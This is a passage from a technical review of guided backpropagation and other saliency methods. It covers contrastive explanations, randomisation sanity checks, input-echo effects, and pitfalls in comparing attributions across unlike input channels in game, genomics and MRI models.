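- In sequences with both patterns, it never overlooked a strong TAL1 match on the question about both. The gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and a simpler version of DeepLIFT occasionally did.

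If a pattern's positive and negative paths cancel in the full network, guided backpropagation would still credit the pattern because it keeps only the positive paths. This could explain why it credited TAL1 on the wrong question, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The team also compared methods on handwritten digits by erasing the pixels that each method ranked as most specific to one digit rather than another. Guided backpropagation separated the digits poorly, and the team suggested that the discarded negative signals might be why.

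The developers of a competing method ran these tests on small networks, and the DNA test did not use the plain guided map. But Wang and colleagues still raised the objection in their 2024 review, calling the inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback of guided backpropagation.

### A higher logit can mean a lower probability

Even if raising an input does raise a class's logit, the class may become less likely, because its probability also depends on the other logits. For example, suppose there are only two classes and their logits start equal. If one more unit of the input adds 1 to this class's logit and 3 to the other's, this class's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

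With only two classes, such an input always lowers the probability. With more, the outcome depends on how strong the rival is. If nearly all the probability lies with other classes that the input does not affect, both this class and the rival can gain at their expense. The derivative of the probability shows how these effects combine. Write y for a logit, p for a probability, t for the class of interest and s for any other class:

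∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (∂yₜ/∂x − Σ αₛ ∂yₛ/∂x), where αₛ = pₛ/(1 − pₜ)

The weight αₛ is the probability that the model would give class s if class t were impossible. For a small change in the example above, the expression in the large brackets is 1 − 3α, where α is the rival's weight, so the probability of class t falls when α is more than one third.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argued that researchers often confuse explanations of the logit with explanations of the probability. They gave the example of a linear classifier, where adding the same amount to an input's weight for every class shifts all the logits equally. This changes the attribution for a single logit but leaves every probability the same. A broadcast plane in a game model could have this effect, for example if a large lead in points raised the logits of all 34 discards equally. A map for one discard might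 then highlight the score, even though the score did not influence which tile the model chose.

### Contrastive targets

An explanation is contrastive if it answers why the model chose this class rather than another. Wang and Wang compared three ways to build one from attribution maps for single logits:

- Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes.
- Max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival.
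- Weighted contrast subtracts the map of every other class in proportion to its weight αₛ.

When the underlying method is the gradient, weighted contrast is the expression in the large brackets above. It therefore has the same pattern as the gradient of the probability, and a single backward pass from the probability is enough to compute that pattern.

Earlier work used other forms of this idea. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used a picture of a zebra and an elephant to test layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backward through the network. The ordinary maps for the two classes were the same and showed both animals, while the contrastive maps for the zebra showed only the zebra. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred to explain logits, because a probability close to 1 hardly responds to further evidence, but they proposed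 subtracting the mean over all classes to account for the softmax. Wang and Wang found that contrasting with the mean changes little in practice, because with 200 classes, dividing by 199 gives each other class very little weight, and positive and negative maps cancel.

Wang and Wang tested the methods on 50,000 photographs and nine networks by shifting every pixel very slightly in the direction given by each map. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most, and changes in the logit did not match changes in either. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) and confirmed the pattern. Weighted and max contrast raised probability and accuracy, while the plain gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. The reviewers had to correct the published update equations and use a pixel limit three times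 the reported one, which the original team confirmed.

In a test on bird photographs, Wang and Wang took images for which the classifier's second choice had a probability above 0.1, kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for that choice, and blurred the rest. They measured the second choice's share of the top two classes' combined probability. It rose from 0.29 to 0.41 when Grad-CAM started from the logit, and to 0.78 when it started from the probability. Eriksson and colleagues obtained 0.46 and 0.76, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, presumably because Wang and Wang had not described how they drew theirs.

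These results do not carry over directly to guided backpropagation. The equivalence between subtracting maps and starting from the probability depends on linear backward rules, and the guided rule is not linear. With two classes, a user could place +1 on this class and −1 on the rival and run one backward pass, or could run a pass with a seed of +1 for each class and subtract the maps. The two procedures lose different evidence, as the signals at a single active unit show:

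| Unit's weight for this class | Unit's weight for the rival | True effect on the difference between the logits | One pass with both seeds | Two maps, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A single pass drops units that favour the rival class, while subtracting the maps drops units that count against both classes but more strongly against the rival. Anyone who publishes a contrastive guided map should therefore state which procedure they used. Leaving the softmax in place is an error in a map meant for one logit, but it is a form of the single pass and can be a reasonable choice for a contrastive question.

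### What the original purpose permits

Defenders of guided backpropagation can reply that much of this criticism judges the method by a purpose it was not designed for. *Striving for Simplicity* introduced the rule to visualize what a unit responds to, and someone who wants such a picture may not need the signals that the rule discards.

This defence can be made exact in a network with one hidden layer. The logit of the three-channel network splits into a supporting part, h₁ + 3h₃, and an opposing part, h₂. The guided map with a seed of +1 is the true gradient of the supporting part, so the +1 for x₁ is correct for that part but not for the whole logit. A deeper network has no such fixed split, because the rule separates support from opposition again at every layer. Joshi and Guerzhoy interpret high entries more carefully than the usual reading does. They say these entries belong to inputs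 whose increase would further activate units that are already active and contribute to the output.

Implementation invariance also matters less for studying units. ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) compute the same function with different units, so a method for studying units may reasonably give different results for them.

The defence works best for photographs, where a viewer looks at the shape formed by thousands of entries. The outline of a wine glass remains recognisable even if many of its pixels have the wrong value. When the channels hold different kinds of data, the user often reads a single entry or channel total on its own, and an error there changes the conclusion. For the brain tumour model, a guided map can support the claim that the T1C scan feeds active units that favour the predicted grade, but not that brighter values in that scan would raise the score or that the scan was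 necessary for the prediction.

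## Does the map depend on the class and on the trained weights?

A map that explains why a program chose one move should change when the user asks about a different move. It should also change when random numbers replace the trained weights, because a random network has learned nothing for the map to explain. Experiments published between 2018 and 2020 found that guided backpropagation often fails both tests. Other researchers have corrected some of these results and questioned what the tests show.

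### How a map can repeat the input

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel argued that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, whichever class the user asks about. A network with one position and two binary input channels, a and b, shows how this can happen. It has four filters, each with one weight for a and one for b: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter feeds two identical hidden units. One has a weight of +1 in the logit for move A and −1 in the logit for move B, and the other has the opposite weights. The two units cancel, so both logits are 0 for every input.

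| Input (a, b) | Gradient map | DeconvNet map | Guided map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The gradient map is correct because no change to the input affects either logit. The guided rule removes the unit in each pair whose gradient is negative, so nothing cancels the other unit. It also removes every filter that is inactive for this input. The remaining filters respond positively to the input, and their weights add up to a pattern with the same shape as the input. DeconvNet keeps the inactive filters too, and the weights of all four filters add up to zero.

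Each map in the table is the same for both moves, and the guided map is also the same for a seed of −1. This network's output doesn't depend on its input, yet its guided map shows exactly which channels are switched on.

### The argument for random networks

Nie and colleagues proved a general version of this for a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. Let y be a patch of the input, meaning the numbers beneath a filter at one position. Let w be the filter's weights and V the weight that connects the filter, at that position, to the chosen logit. The average signal that one filter sends back to the patch under the guided rule is

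average of max(V, 0) · w · 1[w·y > 0] = (c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. The first factor is the average of V after clipping. The rest is the average over the filters that are active on this patch, and it points in the direction of the patch itself. With many filters, the actual sum comes close to this average, and the overlapping patches add up to a copy of the whole input. The class makes no difference, because the weights for every class come from the same distribution.

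Without the clipping, the first factor would be the average of V, which is zero, so the gradient map of a random network is noise. DeconvNet clips V but includes inactive filters, and the average of all filters is also zero, so its map is noise too. Max-pooling changes this for DeconvNet because it mostly selects active units, which has nearly the same effect as excluding inactive filters.

The proof assumes that every patch has the same length ‖y‖ and that there are enough filters for an accurate average. The number of filters needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. Convolutional filters have few weights because they cover only a small patch, which is why Nie and colleagues named local connections as a second cause of the clear pictures. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, they estimated that at most a few thousand filters would bring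 the error below 0.1.

A recognisable picture takes far fewer filters. Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and the cat was visible in the guided map. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has 150,528 weights, one for every number in the photograph. The guided map from a network with 4,096 hidden units was noise. Even when the team shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the picture was worse than that from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

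The same argument applies to deep random networks, because the signals that reach the first layer still behave approximately like independent draws with mean zero. The guided map of a random VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

### What training changes

The proof does not cover trained networks, because trained weights are not independent draws from a normal distribution. Nie and colleagues offered a looser argument for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, leaving a filtered copy of the input.

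The second half of the argument is that the map barely depends on the class. In VGG-16, the guided map is a weighted sum of the maps for the individual units in the first fully connected layer. Clipping makes these weights non-negative, so if every unit has nearly the same map, the sum has nearly the same pattern whatever the class. As evidence that the units are alike, Nie and colleagues showed that the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units have very similar histograms. This evidence is weak because two units can have the same histogram and still assign large weights to different features.

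Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing:

- For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the gradient.
- They changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, and the guided map hardly changed.
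- They kept the trained weights up to the first layer of the last convolutional block and left the later layers random. The guided map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network.
- They replaced the weights of a single layer with random ones. With a random first layer the map was blurry, while a random layer in the last convolutional block left it clean.

The distances in the first experiment do not show that the gradient map picks out the right pixels for each class, because the gradient maps for two classes were also far apart in the random network, which had learned nothing. A map has to depend on the class to explain a choice between classes, but a map that is only noise can also depend on the class.

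### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison with random weights into a general test. They compute a map for a trained network, replace its weights with random ones, compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it cannot help anyone debug the model.

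In the cascading version, random weights replace the trained weights in the output layer first, then in the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In the layer-by-layer version, only one layer is randomised at a time, and the others keep their trained weights. The main test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which the team randomised in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

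They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the entries, which compares their order from lowest to highest
- the rank correlation of the entries' absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps

The team calibrated the measures by comparing gradient maps with random noise. All four values were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value indicates similarity.

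The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the guided backpropagation map did not change in any network, however many layers they randomised. For example, they used an X-ray of a hand from a competition to estimate children's age from their bones, and the guided map from the trained model was almost indistinguishable from the one from a model with completely random weights.

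Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the test and obtained different guided maps. They confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own test, the map still stayed the same when only the last layer of VGG-16 was randomised. These results agree with those of Nie and colleagues for partly random networks, where the early convolutional layers affected the map and the later layers hardly did. The stronger claim that the map does not depend on the weights at all no longer has good support.

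Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on the labels by training a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and classes. Its guided maps looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but they still marked most of the digit as positive, so a viewer could have mistaken them for valid explanations.

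They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. Nie and colleagues made the same comparison and noticed that guided backpropagation, unlike the edge detector, also removes some of the background.

In a table in their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation as a derivative with modified rules that fails the randomisation check. They present the failure as an experimental finding by Adebayo and colleagues, not a theorem. They conclude that a map so insensitive to the weights cannot on its own support strong claims about a model's reasoning. The same table lists layer-wise relevance propagation as passing, although Sixt and colleagues found that several of its variants fail. A single verdict per method can therefore hide differences between its variants.

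### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason why many modified backward rules ignore the last layers. Their main result concerns rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as one common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Under these rules, the backward pass multiplies the signal by one matrix per layer, and no matrix has a negative entry.

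For example, suppose two classes start with the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer multiplies the signal by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Cosine similarity measures how closely two signals point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical.

| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
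| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

By the theorem, a product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of one vector. The individual matrices must converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A rank-1 matrix turns every signal into a multiple of the same vector, so the class can change only the scale or sign of the map. The scale disappears when software normalises the map for display.

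This theorem does not cover guided backpropagation. The guided rule clips the signal but still multiplies it by weights of both signs, so the matrices have negative entries. What the rule clips also depends on the signal, so the signals for two classes generally pass through different matrices. Sixt and colleagues acknowledged that the clipping causes a different kind of failure and cited the analysis by Nie and colleagues to explain it.

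They did test guided backpropagation. They replaced the signal at a late layer with random vectors, continued the backward pass and measured how closely the results aligned. They used 200 ImageNet images, with five vectors for each. They reported a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a network with residual connections, for all the modified rules except DeepLIFT and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is close to an ordinary gradient.

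A separate calculation shows how clipping can align signals even when the weights have both signs. In a wide, fully connected network with random weights, the signals for two classes initially have a cosine similarity of about 0. The first clipping removes the negative values from both signals, which raises the expected similarity to 1/π, or about 0.32. The next layer's random weights leave the angle roughly unchanged, and the second clipping raises the similarity to 0.49. After ten ReLU layers it is about 0.87, while in the ordinary gradient, which has no clipping, it stays near 0. A trained network may not match these figures, but the calculation suggests that guided maps usually depend less on the class in deeper networks.

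### Class information in the size of the values

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argued that guided maps contain information about the class, but that normalising the maps hides it. They took photographs with several labelled objects and computed a guided map for each object's class. The maps for two classes had zeros in almost the same entries, but their average values before normalisation differed by up to 80% of the larger average.

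A difference in averages is weak evidence on its own. If one map were twice the other, its average would also be twice as large, but both maps would rank the entries in the same order. Even a rank-1 matrix allows such a difference.

Gu and Tresp therefore also scaled the two maps to the same total and subtracted one from the other, which would leave nothing if the maps differed only in scale. They tested this on photographs that an attacker had altered to mislead the classifier. The result highlighted the head in an unaltered photograph of a dog, but the background and parts of the body in the altered version. Disturbing the pixels highlighted for the wrong class restored more of the classifier's accuracy than using the other maps they tried. This suggests that the ordering of the entries depends on the class to some extent, though the evidence comes from a short workshop paper.

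They divided each colour channel of the map by its own total, because scaling the whole map at once can make one colour vanish. For the brain tumour model, this division would remove the difference between channels that the surgeons wanted to see. Suppose the T1C scan has a total of 80 in the map for one grade and 20 in the map for another. Dividing each channel by its own total makes both totals 1, so subtracting one map from the other shows only where they differ within T1C. Anyone adapting this method to channels of different kinds should also report the original channel totals.

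### What a randomisation test can establish

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task as well as the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so if the trained and random networks both respond to it, a good method should give similar maps for both. The same may apply to ImageNet, where most photographs show a single object in the centre.

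They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from what a random network highlights:

- One network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw the same pictures of a digit, some with a rectangle or circle added. One had to name the digit, and the other had to identify the added shape.
- Another network saw pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to name only the object from one group of classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

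On all three tasks, the guided maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed. In the second and third tasks, the guided maps also marked the correct object, for example the espresso but not the baboon. The gradient maps did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They judged the maps by eye on example images. Adebayo and colleagues had warned about this kind of evidence, although here Yona and Greenfeld knew which object the map should mark.

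These experiments provide better evidence about the trained weights than about the class, because each compares different networks on the same image and none compares one trained network's maps for two classes. The results are compatible with Nie and colleagues' account of trained networks. If the convolutional layers have learned to filter out the baboon, it will be missing from the guided map whichever class the user selects. Together, the studies suggest that a guided map depends on the trained weights, mainly those of the convolutional layers, but only weakly on the class.

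That distinction matters in practice when a network has many possible outputs. Someone looking at a photograph of one object usually has one question about the output, but a mahjong player with up to 14 tiles to discard wants to know why the program chose one over another. A guided map might show which parts of the position the network responds to in general without explaining much about that choice.

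### What recovery would look like in a game

None of these studies tested a stack of game planes, so the following is an inference from their results on photographs. If guided backpropagation partly recovers the input in a chess or mahjong network, the map will show the pieces or tiles that are present, whichever move the user asks about. A plane with many pieces will tend to have a high total, and empty squares will have values near zero. A broadcast plane for the right to castle will have high values across the whole board when the right exists and values near zero when it does not, even if castling has nothing to do with the move.

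The formula for random networks also predicts that the map echoes the input unevenly, because it divides each patch by its length. In a binary patch with n ones, each one gets the value 1/√n, so a lone piece would look more important than a piece in a crowded area. The two-channel network above behaves similarly. It gives a single active channel a value of 2, but gives each channel only 1 when both are active.

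The echo could be weaker for game stacks than for photographs because game stacks have more channels. A 3 × 3 filter on AlphaZero's 119 planes has 1,071 weights, compared with 27 for a colour photograph. By the scaling in the proof, a random network would need about 40 times as many filters to recover the patch with the same overall error. But the pattern in such a patch is concentrated in a few nonzero entries, so the pieces might still stand out from the noise. Training could also remove channels that the network does not need.

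A map that merely echoes the input would be easy to mistake for an explanation. For example, NAGA's two maps for a discard could both highlight the same tiles, and a player would probably find both reasonable, because the tiles in the hand and on the table are relevant to almost any discard. Similarly, in an MRI model, a map that shows the outline of the brain is not evidence that the model used that scan.

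One can test whether the map depends on the class by computing guided maps for two different moves in the same position and comparing them with each other and with the raw input. Rank correlation suits this better than SSIM, since most channels have no visual structure to compare. The gradient maps for the same two moves serve as a reference. The comparison should use the maps before they are multiplied by the input, because that multiplication makes the input show up in any method's map. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying images by random numbers. The images remained visible, especially when most of their pixels were zero.

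If the two guided maps nearly match each other and the input, they do not explain the choice between the moves. If they match each other but not the input, they may show what the network responds to in general. The maps can also match because both moves depend on the same facts, as when a player could discard either of two neighbouring tiles, so the comparison needs many positions and pairs of moves that have little in common.

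## Comparing entries across unlike channels

People who compute a map for unlike channels usually want to rank its entries to report which pieces, scans or variables mattered most. The ranking can be meaningless even if every entry is a correct derivative, because the channels may use different units, such as a tile, a thousand points or a degree. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps share this problem. Much of it arises in the first layer of weights, which both methods use in the same way.

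### Units and zero points

Suppose a mahjong model has a channel for the player's score and a binary channel for a tile in the hand, and its logit is a weighted sum of the two. The score can be in units of 1,000 points or 100,000 points. The second unit is a hundred times larger, so the score's weight must also be a hundred times larger to give the same function.

| How the score enters | Value at 30,000 points | Weight of the score | Weight of the tile |
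|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of points | 30 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Points divided by 100,000 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 |

The score adds 1.2 to the logit in both versions, and the two models give the same output for every hand, but the tile ranks first in one map and the score ranks first in the other. In a deep network, dividing a channel by some number and multiplying its first-layer weights by the same number leaves every activation unchanged. It also leaves the signals in the backward pass unchanged, under both the gradient rule and the guided rule, so only the channel's entries change, and they are multiplied by that number.

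Multiplying each entry by its input value solves this problem, since 0.04 · 30 and 4 · 0.3 are both 1.2. But the product depends on which score the channel represents as zero. If the programmer subtracts the starting score of 25,000 points, the channel holds 5 instead of 30, and the bias rises by 1 to compensate. The score's product then falls from 1.2 to 0.2, below the tile's 0.5. For a player with exactly 25,000 points, the product would be zero.

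Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the effect of shifting all pixel values by a constant, using handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixels between 0 and 1, then made a second network for pixels between −1 and 0 by changing only the biases of the first layer. The two networks gave the same outputs, and their gradient maps and guided maps were identical, but their maps of the gradient multiplied by the input differed. Integrated gradients also differed when the baseline was zero, but not when it was the darkest pixel value. Integrated gradients with the darkest-pixel baseline also failed when the team added a checked pattern to every image.

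Kindermans and colleagues noted that gradient and guided maps stay the same between two networks only if the networks have the same weights. Changing a unit alters the weights, so the maps may differ.

A common remedy is to divide each channel by its standard deviation. An entry then gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, which works reasonably well for temperature and humidity but distorts comparisons between binary channels. A binary channel that is 1 half of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that is 1 in 1% of cases has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If switching on either channel adds 0.5 to the logit, their entries after standardisation are 0.25 and 0.05. The rarer channel looks five times less important, although switching it on has the same effect.

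Another option is to choose a meaningful change for each channel, such as one tile or 8,000 points, and multiply the channel's entry by that change. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the tile and 0.32 for the score, whatever units the programmer used. The ranking still depends on which changes are chosen, but readers can see and dispute them.

### Broadcast planes

Suppose every cell of a chess model's castling plane has an entry of 0.05, and one square in the knight plane has an entry of 1.0. On a heatmap, the knight stands out and the castling plane looks almost blank. But gaining or losing the castling right changes all 64 cells together, so its first-order effect is 64 · 0.05 = 3.2, more than three times the knight's.

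Every cell of a broadcast plane is a copy of one number, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to that number is the sum of the gradient's entries over the plane. Summing is also correct for a guided map, in the sense that guided backpropagation would give the same sum at the original number if the copying step were part of the network. This is because the guided rule clips gradients only at ReLUs, and copying involves none.

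The entries have to be summed with their signs. If half of the 64 cells in a castling-right channel have entries of 0.05 and the other half have −0.05, the entries sum to zero, and changing the castling right has no effect on the logit to first order. The sum of their absolute values would still be 3.2.

The pattern within a broadcast plane can also mislead. When a 3 × 3 filter slides over a board with a border of zeros, it covers a central square in nine of its positions but a corner square in only four. The plane's entries may therefore be larger in the centre than at the corners. A viewer could mistake this for attention to the centre of the board, but it comes only from the way the filter moves.

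### One-hot groups

A one-hot group is a set of binary channels of which exactly one is 1 at each position, such as the four letter channels of a DNA model. A board game model could use three channels per square, one each for an empty square, the player's own piece and an opponent's piece. The two units below take one such square as input, and their outputs match for each of its three states.

| Weights (empty, own, opponent's) | Bias | Output if empty | Output if own piece | Output if opponent's piece |
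|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| (1.1, 1.9, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The second unit has 1 added to each weight and 1 subtracted from the bias. These changes cancel out because exactly one channel is on. If the output is the logit, each unit's gradient map and guided map both consist of its three weights. The opponent's piece has a negative entry for the first unit and a positive entry for the second, so neither the sign nor the size of that entry has meaning alone. Only the differences between entries in the group are meaningful. For both units, the entry for the player's own piece is 1.3 higher than the entry for an opponent's piece, and replacing an opponent's piece with the player's own raises the logit by 1.3.

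Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) described this problem for DNA and proposed a correction in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. The four numbers at a position always add up to 1, so all valid inputs lie on a plane in four-dimensional space. Training doesn't constrain the network's output away from that plane, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to it is arbitrary. That part is the same for all four letters, so subtracting the average of the four entries from each entry removes it. In the board example, the averages are 0.2 and 1.2, and both maps become (−0.1, 0.7, −0.6).

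The arbitrary part was often large. In the networks the team examined, the gradient made an angle of more than 60° with the plane of valid inputs at about 5–15% of positions. At 60°, the arbitrary part is 87% as long as the whole gradient. The team also built artificial sequences with known important patterns and trained each network from 50 random starting points. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the known patterns. It changed the maps most where all four entries had the same sign.

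Majdandzic and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, but the correction removes the arbitrary constant there too. Adding a constant to a group's weights in a first-layer unit and subtracting it from the bias leaves the unit's activation and backward signal unchanged, so every entry in the group shifts by the same amount. Subtracting the average cancels the shift. The correction does not fix the errors the guided rule makes at the ReLUs. The subtraction has to come before any step that takes absolute values or sets negative entries to zero, because those steps treat the two maps in the example differently.

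A user has to check that the channels form a one-hot group. AlphaZero's 12 piece planes do not, because they are all 0 on an empty square. Each entry therefore estimates the effect of putting that piece on the square, compared with leaving it empty. If any piece on a square would block an attack, all 12 entries may rightly be positive, and subtracting their average would hide this. Suphx's channels for who deals form a one-hot group if exactly one of them is on. They are also broadcast planes, so the user should first add up the entries in each channel and then subtract the group's average.

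The correction also fails for categories that never occur at a position. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) gives the example of 30,483 nine-letter RNA sequences that all have G in fourth place. A model could add any multiple of the channel for A at that place without changing its output on any of them. If the multiple is θ, the corrected entries are ¾θ for A and −¼θ for each of the other letters, and the data do not determine θ. A chess network has a similar gap because pawns never stand on the first or last rank. A convolutional network uses the same filters on all squares, so its pawn entries on those ranks extrapolate from other ranks, but no training game tests them.

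### Changes that break the rules

An entry describes what happens when one input number changes and all the others stay fixed. In a game, this change often produces an illegal position. Raising a number in the king plane adds a second king, and raising one on an occupied square puts two pieces in the same place.

Real changes to a position alter several inputs at once, and their joint effect can be very different from any single entry. Suppose White's rook stands on a1, where the rook plane has an entry of 0.8, and the entry for d1 is 0.9. Both entries are large, but if the rook stood on d1 instead, the logit would change by only −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 to first order. White would also lose the right to castle on that side, which would change all 64 cells of the broadcast plane for that right from 1 to 0. If each cell has an entry of 0.01, this lowers the logit by 0.64, and the total effect becomes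 −0.54. The planes for earlier positions would change too.

Even this total is only an estimate, because a derivative describes small changes and switching a binary entry is a large one. In games, it is usually better to construct the alternative position and run the network on it. Attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient in small steps, which is not possible with discrete inputs such as Go positions. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead looked for positions that mislead Go programs by adding one or two moves to the game record. They used a strong program to check that the new stones barely changed the chances of winning. In 58% of the games they tried, two such stones made KataGo play a losing move, even with a search of 50 simulations.

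Physical laws link weather variables. The temperature of a layer of air affects its thickness, for example, so changing the temperature alone describes an atmosphere that could hardly exist. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review by Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), lists correlated inputs and inputs unlike any real state among the things that can distort the size or direction of an explanation.

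### Suppressor channels

A suppressor channel contains no information about the answer, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another channel. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a simple example from brain recordings. One channel measures the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second measures only the heartbeat:

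- x₁ = signal + heartbeat
- x₂ = heartbeat

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. If the signal is 2 and the heartbeat is 3, the model computes 5 − 3 = 2. Both weights have the same size, so a researcher might conclude that both channels contain the brain signal.

A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ on average in the first channel but not in the second. The first channel's correlation with the class is 0.83, and the second's is 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

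Whether the weight is misleading depends on the question it is used to answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between a feature's influence on the model and its statistical relation to the answer. Its example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can correct for this difference and make better diagnoses. A map showing that the model uses sex is correct, but a doctor who concludes from it that sex is a risk factor is wrong about the disease.

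Guided backpropagation may or may not show a suppressor, depending on where the network does the subtraction. For the input (5, 3), these two networks both return 2:

| Network | Gradient map | Guided map |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the second network, the guided rule discards the negative signal, so the suppressor, x₂, disappears from the map. The map happens to show correctly which channels contain the signal, but it is wrong about which channels the model uses, because changing x₂ changes the output of both networks equally.

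To fix this in linear models, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between the channel and the model's output. The model x₁ − x₂ outputs the signal itself. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent, the covariance is zero for x₂ and positive for x₁.

Nonlinear models are harder to correct, because a suppressor's derivative can change from one input to the next. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and noise d. The three channels are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. An ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), or (−1, 2, 3) when s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, so the channel that contains only noise has the largest entry.

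Researchers have since built benchmarks to measure how often this kind of error occurs. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated grey 64 × 64 pixel images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The classes depended on the shapes in four ways, three of them nonlinear. In one version, they smoothed the noise, so that pixels beside a shape shared noise with pixels inside it and could therefore act as suppressors. They applied 16 explanation methods across three kinds of model and measured how much importance fell on the shapes.

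In most cases, the explanations were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that used no information about the model beat nearly all the methods on two of the nonlinear problems. Clark and colleagues found too much variation between problems and models to name a best method.

Gjølbye and colleagues extended the covariance remedy to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal, which they compared with guided backpropagation and other explanation methods. PatternLocal fits a linear approximation around one input, then uses similar training examples to find which features vary with the approximation's output. It did much better than the other explanation methods on the nonlinear problems, although edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes could move and rotate over smoothed noise. They tuned each method's settings on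 images for which they knew the right answer, which users of a real model cannot do.

These benchmarks are limited evidence about channel stacks because their images have a single channel, so the suppressors are neighbouring pixels rather than whole channels. They also score a map by how pixels relate to classes, so they would count a map as wrong if it correctly showed that the model used the background to remove noise. Suppose the brain tumour model uses the T2 scan only to correct the brightness of the T1C scan. A surgeon who asks about T2 should be told that the model uses it, but that it does not show the tumour's grade.

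### Duplicated channels

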